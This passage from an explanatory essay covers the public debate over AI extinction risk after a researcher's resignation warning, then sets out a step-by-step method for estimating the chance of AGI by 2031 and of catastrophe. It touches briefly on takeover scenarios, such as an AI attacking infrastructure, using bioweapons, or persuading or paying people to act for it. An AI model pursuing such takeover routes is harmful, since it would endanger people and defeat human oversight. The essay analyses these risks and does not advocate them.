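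The estimate wasn't new either. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that Geoffrey Hinton had long put the risk of extinction at 10–20%, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". People who already knew this had little reason to become more worried because of Coxon, but millions evidently didn't know it.

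### How the critics answered

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted him as a source on what people at the companies think. But Marcus doubted that working on AI gives someone expertise in how the rest of the world works, and complained that he had never seen a sophisticated account of how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. It is fair to ask for one. According to Cantrill, Coxon mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" but did not elaborate.

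Cantrill himself objects that intelligence isn't enough, because an AI also has to act in the physical world, where it depends on machines that people build and control. Robots can't yet take over that work, and he sees no sign that they will soon enough. This is a good argument against extinction by 2030. It is weaker against extinction later, when robots may be much better, and it doesn't account for an AI that persuades or pays people to act for it.

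Emily Bender and Alex Hanna reject the premise that AI will become so powerful. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, call doom "the narrative of Big Tech" and recommend Bender and Hanna's book, *The AI Con*. The book describes doomers and boosters as "two sides of the same coin", since both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable, and it calls the evidence for doom scenarios thin or nonexistent. Bender and Hanna are right that both groups expect powerful AI, but many of those who warn of doom want a ban, which would make no sense if they thought AI's development was inevitable. It has also become harder to deny that AI is powerful, at least in mathematics and programming.

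Someone can reject Coxon's conclusion and still take AI risks seriously. Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but worries about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats. Lambert also fears that the argument over extinction will draw attention away from these threats.

### Is doom talk marketing?

Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls warnings from AI companies a "human extinction humble brag". Hamiel argues that claiming a product could wipe out humanity makes it seem powerful, which attracts investors, and that rivals must then issue their own warnings or their models will look inferior. The timing added to the suspicion, because Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. Other critics suspect the companies of inviting regulation that only large firms could afford to follow.

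Part of this charge is that the fear is fake, but the evidence is mostly against that. In parliamentary testimony published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger pointed out that the concern is decades older than either company. Many academics share it, and the AI Impacts surveys have found substantial worry among researchers since 2016. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) draws on several months of conversations with dozens of people inside the companies and describes them as increasingly frightened.

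Coxon also gave up Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because staff must stay six months before they own any, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still has a stake in OpenAI, so he could in theory profit from hype about AI. But he suggested a temporary ban on improving models, which would presumably make that stake less valuable.

An executive's warning is weaker evidence of sincerity because the executive gives up little by making it. Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." As paddo observes, Amodei had just published an essay calling for a slower pace but not a halt to training, so his agreement with Coxon didn't commit Anthropic to what Coxon had asked for.

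Marcus argues instead that a decade of doom talk has made the leading AI companies richer, because investors put in billions more whenever someone says AI will kill us all. This could be true even if everyone is sincere. It may have been true when the companies had little to sell, but by September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, which is a simpler reason to invest. OpenAI also backs political groups that attack the people who spread doom talk, which would be strange if such talk were reliably good for business.

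Even if we could prove that the warnings raise share prices, we still wouldn't know whether they are true. If a company benefits from a claim, that is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't, and such evidence exists for AI risk.

### Pressures to understate the risk

Companies also have commercial reasons to sound calm. Customers, regulators and insurers may be wary of a product whose makers call it deadly. After Coxon resigned, Anthropic's statement praised the company's safeguards, and OpenAI declined to comment to several news outlets. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. If he is right, the industry's public statements understate its leaders' fears.

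People who speak up also risk ridicule. Marcus describes false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, and a thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that Elon Musk called the episode a "psy-op", and The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". A researcher who privately agreed with Coxon might well stay quiet after seeing this.

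Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called the response to Coxon a preference cascade, in which people reveal what they already believed once they see that others agree. Researchers had reported similar fears in anonymous surveys for years, so this describes them better than an availability cascade, in which people come to believe something because they keep hearing it. An availability cascade may better describe the wider public, since many people were hearing these estimates for the first time.

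How strange an AI forecast sounds is a poor guide to whether it will come true, yet some people dismiss the risk of human extinction because it sounds absurd. Cantrill tells readers that their "incredulity is warranted" and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. It is reasonable to demand strong evidence for a claim of extinction. But Marcus dismissed the idea that AI would soon solve a Millennium-type problem, and it solved one 14 months later. That doesn't make extinction likely, though it does show that people can dismiss AI forecasts too quickly.

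Press summaries of expert opinion can also be too reassuring. The Philadelphia Inquirer's article states that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of "imminent danger to the entire species". Yet many researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Both can be true because the survey question had no deadline, but someone who read only the article would probably be surprised by the survey result.

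### What the public believes

Extinction does not seem to be most people's main worry about AI, despite the viral posts. The Seismic Foundation found that the public ranked it last among possible concerns, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The foundation is a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, so it had little motive to play down public concern. However, a ranking doesn't show how likely people think extinction is. Someone might put it last because they think it's impossible, or because losing their job is a more immediate worry.

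Opposition to the AI industry is much broader. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 64% of respondents said building data centers rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov both found that at least 71% opposed a data center in their own area. This opposition helps explain why politicians of both parties responded to Coxon so quickly, but it is a poor measure of belief in doom, because people can object to a data center for its noise and electricity use.

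The public also expects slower progress than specialists do, at least on the software tasks in the LEAP survey. Both that survey and Seismic's ranking predate September 2026, so neither can show whether Coxon's posts changed people's minds.

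## How to combine the evidence into one estimate

The following procedure combines evidence such as a base rate of 1.3%, a survey date of 2050 and a headline about 2027 into one estimate. Nearly every step requires judgment, but the procedure keeps the judgments separate, so two people who reach different estimates can see which judgments they disagree on.

1. Fix the definition and the date. Here that means AGI, as defined at the outset, before the end of 2031.
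2. Start from a base rate.
3. Update on the evidence about AI's capabilities and the speed of AI research.
4. Compare the result with surveys and with forecasters who have a scored record.
5. Correct for filtered sources.
6. Only then estimate the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives.

### Updating the base rate

Updating is easiest with odds. Laplace's rule gives a 6.6% chance of AGI within five years, which is odds of 5 to 71. Updating means multiplying those odds by how many times as likely the evidence is if AGI arrives by 2031 than if it doesn't. Evidence that is three times as likely changes the odds to 15 to 71, or a probability of about 17%.

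| Evidence is likelier if AGI is near by a factor of | Starting from 1.3% | Starting from 4.0% | Starting from 6.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 11% | 17% |
| 10 | 12% | 30% | 41% |
| 30 | 29% | 56% | 68% |

The lower starting points, 1.3% and 6.6%, are Davidson's conservative and optimistic figures for ambitious technologies. To reach even odds, the evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 74 starting from 1.3%, or by about 14 starting from 6.6%.

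These factors are judgments. Suppose AI had a 60% chance of reaching its actual 2026 abilities if AGI is coming by 2031. The factor is that 60% divided by the chance of the same abilities if AGI is not coming by 2031. A chance of 20% gives a factor of 3, 6% gives 10, and 2% gives 30. Someone who thinks AI could easily spend decades proving theorems and writing software without mastering most office work should choose a smaller factor than someone who expects the other skills to follow quickly.

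Use of a large factor is justified when people who doubt near-term AGI would not have expected the evidence. Examples would be an AI choosing and completing a good research project by itself, or rapid progress on the messy tasks inside companies. The factor should be near 1 for evidence that both sides expected. For example, Erdil already expects AI to beat any game on Steam within a year, so that achievement would give little reason to doubt Erdil's 2040 date.

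The chance of a measurement error also limits the factor. Suppose METR had a 10% chance of reporting a doubling of Anthropic's pace even if AGI were not near. The report could then be at most ten times as likely if AGI were near, because no probability exceeds 100%.

### Ten forecasters and one METR report

Many forecasters also expect AGI soon, but this justifies raising the 41% estimate only if they know something the reader hasn't already counted.

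Suppose two forecasters both start at 6.6% and end at 40%. Each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by about 9.5. If their evidence is independent, the reader should apply both factors, which gives 86%. If both relied on the same METR report, the combined estimate is still 40%, and eight more forecasters who relied on it would not change that.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out which formula to use for each kind of relation between sources. Multiplying the odds of two forecasts is correct only if the forecasters have independent evidence and the reader corrects for the base rate they both started from. Without that correction, the two 40% forecasts would combine to 31%, because the low base rate would count twice.

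Many arguments for short timelines rely on the same source, METR. Lifland and colleagues fitted their model to METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress. The philosopher Williams's *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) cites the same estimate, as well as METR's time horizons. The horizons are also central to Todd's *The most important graph in AI*, and Sarma and colleagues use them as evidence on how fast AI might automate research. If METR has made a serious mistake, all of these arguments are weaker.

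Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human completion times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. The journalist Thompson reports that Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, has said people are "reading too much into the graph".

The overlap is only partial, because Williams also cites AI's mathematical proofs and the forecasting record, which don't depend on METR. Readers can list the evidence behind each forecast, cross out anything they have already counted, and update only on what remains. Their own evidence can overlap too. Longer time horizons and faster research at Anthropic partly reflect the same model improvements, so a factor of 5 for each doesn't justify a factor of 25 for both.

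### Pooling forecasts that disagree

Survey respondents and respected forecasters have usually seen most of the evidence a reader has, so their estimates are better used as second opinions than as additional factors. Two common ways to combine such opinions are to average the probabilities or to take the geometric mean of the odds. To take the geometric mean, convert each probability p to odds p/(1 − p), multiply the odds together, take the nth root for n forecasts, and convert the result back to a probability.

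| Forecasts | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion before 2029: Erdil 20%, Kokotajlo 50% | 35% | 33% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100: skeptics 0.12%, concerned group 20% | 10% | 1.7% |

(Kokotajlo's figure is really "above 50%". The second row uses the final medians from the 2023 collaboration.)

The choice of method hardly matters for the first pair, but it changes the answer sixfold for the second. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that the geometric method gives much more weight to very low forecasts than the average does. If the skeptics had said 1% instead of 0.12%, the average would still be about 10%, but the geometric mean would rise from 1.7% to 4.8%.

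Tammet and colleagues show that averaging probabilities is right when exactly one of several alternatives holds and each forecast gives the probability under one of them. A reader who thinks either the skeptics or the concerned group understands AI correctly, but has no idea which, therefore has a reason to use their average, 10%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a similar case, in which one expert gives 1%, another gives 10%, and the reader doesn't know whom to trust. The geometric mean is right in other cases, such as when two forecasters have independent evidence but each reports log-odds twice as extreme as their own evidence warrants.

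Experiments don't show that any one method of combining forecasts is clearly best. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined forecasts of real events by pairs of AI models and compared each pair with a stronger model. The simple average matched or beat the stronger model in 6% of 1,121 pairs, and the geometric method did so in 5%. Learning the weights from past forecasts raised the averaging method's rate to 28%. Adding more models did not reliably help. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally beat the mean in human forecasting tournaments, because outliers affect it less.

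Nobody can learn weights for AGI forecasts this way yet, and Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI expertise versus forecasting skill.

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) states that an average of probabilities is typically not extreme enough. Some researchers therefore move the pooled forecast closer to 0 or 1. This makes sense if each forecaster has different evidence, but it would be a mistake if they have all read the same report.

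For AGI by 2031, a reader might combine their own estimate of 41% with the LEAP experts' figure, which is below 20%. If the reader uses 20% for the experts, both methods give about 30%. Metaculus users' forecasts imply closer to 40%. If the reader's own estimate is far from all of these, the next step is to find the assumption that explains the difference, starting with the definition of AGI.

### Tracing a claim to its source

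In February 2026, the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer published an essay called "Something Big Is Happening". The critic Marcus complained in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views* that the essay gave no data for a claim about the latest systems. According to the newsletter 100 School, the essay cited METR's data and later passed 80 million views. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) accepted that AI can do complex tasks at record speed, but called the essay's other conclusions irresponsible.

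The number of views Shumer's essay received doesn't make AGI any more likely. The essay offers one person's testimony about his work and a reference to METR's measurements, which a careful reader has already counted. METR's own account is the better source for what it measured, when, and with what caveats. METR (2026) warns that speculating about time horizons of months or years is "fraught", partly because all of its tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. People can easily leave out a caveat like this when they repost a claim.

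Tracing also helps with filtered sources, which can mislead even a reader who weighs every argument correctly. Someone who hears about AI mainly from enthusiasts should look for failed tests, such as Epoch AI's attempt to get models to invent a training method, while someone who reads mainly skeptics should look for cases where AI advanced faster than forecast. The reader should then adjust the factor to reflect what the search finds. Lowering it from 10 to 7, for example, reduces the estimate from 41% to 33%.

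### Discounting a speaker without ignoring the argument

A social discount reduces the weight a reader gives to the fact that someone believes a claim. If a chief executive would predict AGI within three years whatever the evidence, the prediction should not change the reader's estimate. But if the executive also publishes data, the data still need checking, and the executive's motives are a reason to check them carefully.

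In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader called Jim, who asked whether Patel had "a real job" that involved using AI every day and said that people who did weren't seeing what Patel described. Patel's job is irrelevant to whether AI will automate research, but Jim's report from work is evidence, though only from one workplace. It fits the data showing that AI does worse on messy tasks, and Patel agrees that models are less useful because they learn poorly on the job.

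Williams makes a similar distinction about the people he affectionately calls "crazy". He is skeptical that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years, but says that many well-informed people expect it and that no argument against it is decisive. He thinks the best objections concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction.

Both sides make predictable errors:

| Error | Effect on the estimate | Why it is wrong |
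|---|---|---|
| Dismissing a forecast because its believers are odd | Too low | Their oddness affects their testimony, but the data and arguments stand on their own |
| Demanding "extraordinary evidence" after starting from a low base rate | Too low | The base rate already allows for how rarely such changes happen |
| Treating a missed date as a refutation when the forecaster gave it a 20% chance | Too low | A miss was the likelier outcome |
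| Treating a viral post as new evidence | Too high | Its popularity adds nothing to the evidence it repeats |
| Updating again on each new benchmark record | Too high | The trend may already have predicted it |
| Dropping the words "if nobody slows down" | Usually too high | The condition may not hold |
| Treating the chance of AGI as the chance of doom | Too high | Catastrophe requires further steps |

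### Adding catastrophe

The last two errors are easy to make with forecasts like those of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, and a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Multiplying the two wouldn't give the chance of disaster within a year, because the 50% isn't tied to that year. Neither figure is an overall forecast, since both apply only if people don't slow development.

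The chance of a catastrophe from AGI that arrives before the end of 2031 is the chance of AGI by then times the chance of catastrophe if it arrives. With a 30% chance of AGI, the result depends almost entirely on the chance of catastrophe if it arrives.

| Source of the second number | Catastrophe if AGI arrives | Catastrophe from AGI by 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics in the 2023 collaboration | 0.13% | 0.04% |
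| Carlsmith's 2021 premises, with the first two certain | 9.9% | 3% |
| Concerned group in the 2023 collaboration | 22% | 7% |

The figures in the first and last rows are each group's median divided by the 90% chance the group gave to very capable AI this century, which is only a rough conversion. The catastrophe could come decades after 2031. AGI that arrives after 2031 would add more risk, so these figures are not a complete p(doom).

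Changing the evidence factor from 3 to 30 raises the chance of AGI from 17% to 68%, which multiplies the risk by four, but replacing the skeptics' estimate of catastrophe with the concerned group's multiplies the risk by about 170. For a reader worried about doom, that disagreement is therefore worth more time than the question of whether AGI will arrive in 2029 or 2032.

### Acting on a modest probability

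An outcome can be unlikely and still worth preparing for. Tammet and colleagues use a standard rule that a precaution costing C, which prevents a loss of L, is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds C/L. For example, a $20 precaution against a $100 loss is worthwhile if the loss is more than 20% likely.

Most AI precautions would reduce the risk of catastrophe without eliminating it, so the calculation should use only the reduction. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a safety research program would cut its probability by a tenth. The program would be worth up to $30 billion if the risk is 3%, and up to $400 million if the risk is 0.04%. Even a skeptic can therefore have good reason to pay for some preparation. These sums are too low for extinction, which would be a far greater loss.

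80,000 Hours compares AGI to an airplane that 30% of experts say will explode. Nobody would board it just because the other 70% disagreed. The comparison is a good argument against ignoring the risk, but it makes caution look too easy. Unlike skipping a flight, stopping AI development would delay benefits such as new medicines and require rival countries to cooperate.

Sarma and colleagues write that if AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments haven't prepared, companies could release dangerous systems without safeguards. But badly designed rules could protect large companies from competitors and prevent useful research without anyone knowing what was lost. Taken to extremes, the argument from catastrophic risk "can justify almost any level of precautionary spending".

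They recommend starting with measures that would be useful no matter when AGI arrives, such as government expertise and the ability to test advanced systems. More costly measures can wait for a trigger agreed in advance. Their examples of triggers include AI completing several-week software projects by itself and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Waiting is risky because, under the shortest timelines, there may be little time between the trigger and AGI.

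Agreeing on a probability doesn't settle what to do. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo both think the world needs a serious plan, whichever of them is right about the chance of an intelligence explosion, though Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development.

### Bets and dated predictions

A bet forces people to say what they expect and gives them a reason not to exaggerate. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that AI would bring explosive economic growth by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against them. At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of explosive growth is 20%, so the bet makes sense for both sides if his side thinks the chance is higher than that and Moll's side thinks it is lower.

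*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets unusually careful terms. US output per person, adjusted for inflation, must be at least 15% above its previous peak, defined as the highest quarter up to a year earlier. This rules out a simple recovery from a recession. If output fell by 10% and then rose by 15%, it would be only 3.5% above the old peak. The terms also name the official data series, set out what happens if growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, and count only humans as people. A neutral arbiter will settle any dispute.

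Even so, the 20% is an imprecise measure of what either side believes. Money would be worth less to MacAskill's side in a world of enormous wealth, and nothing if everyone were dead, so they might refuse a bet at odds they considered fair. AGI could also arrive without producing 15% growth.

An earlier bet shows how a written test can change minds. In 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought some people in the AI safety community were overstating the chance of dangerous AI within three to seven years. Barnett's *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* offered even odds that no more than one of a list of milestones would occur before 2026. The list included scores above 80% on every subject in the MMLU benchmark and above 90% on MATH. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, at least two years before the deadline. They had underestimated progress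 on the milestones, but the result didn't show that dangerous AI was three to seven years away.

People who don't want to bet can write down a dated prediction and how they will respond to each outcome. Suppose someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2031 at 41% predicts whether AI will reach an 80% time horizon of 40 hours by the end of 2027. METR measured a horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. If that doubles every four months, it will reach 40 hours in the summer of 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it will take until mid-2028. The forecaster gives the milestone an 80% chance if AGI is coming by 2031, and a 40% chance if it isn't.

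If AI reaches the milestone, the odds double and the estimate rises to 58%. If it doesn't, the odds fall by two-thirds and the estimate drops to 19%. These figures ignore the effect of another year passing without AGI. The two estimates average 41% when weighted by how likely each outcome is, which matches the forecaster's starting estimate. Anyone who would become more confident if AI reached the milestone has to become less confident if it doesn't, and writing down both numbers in advance makes it harder to avoid lowering the estimate.
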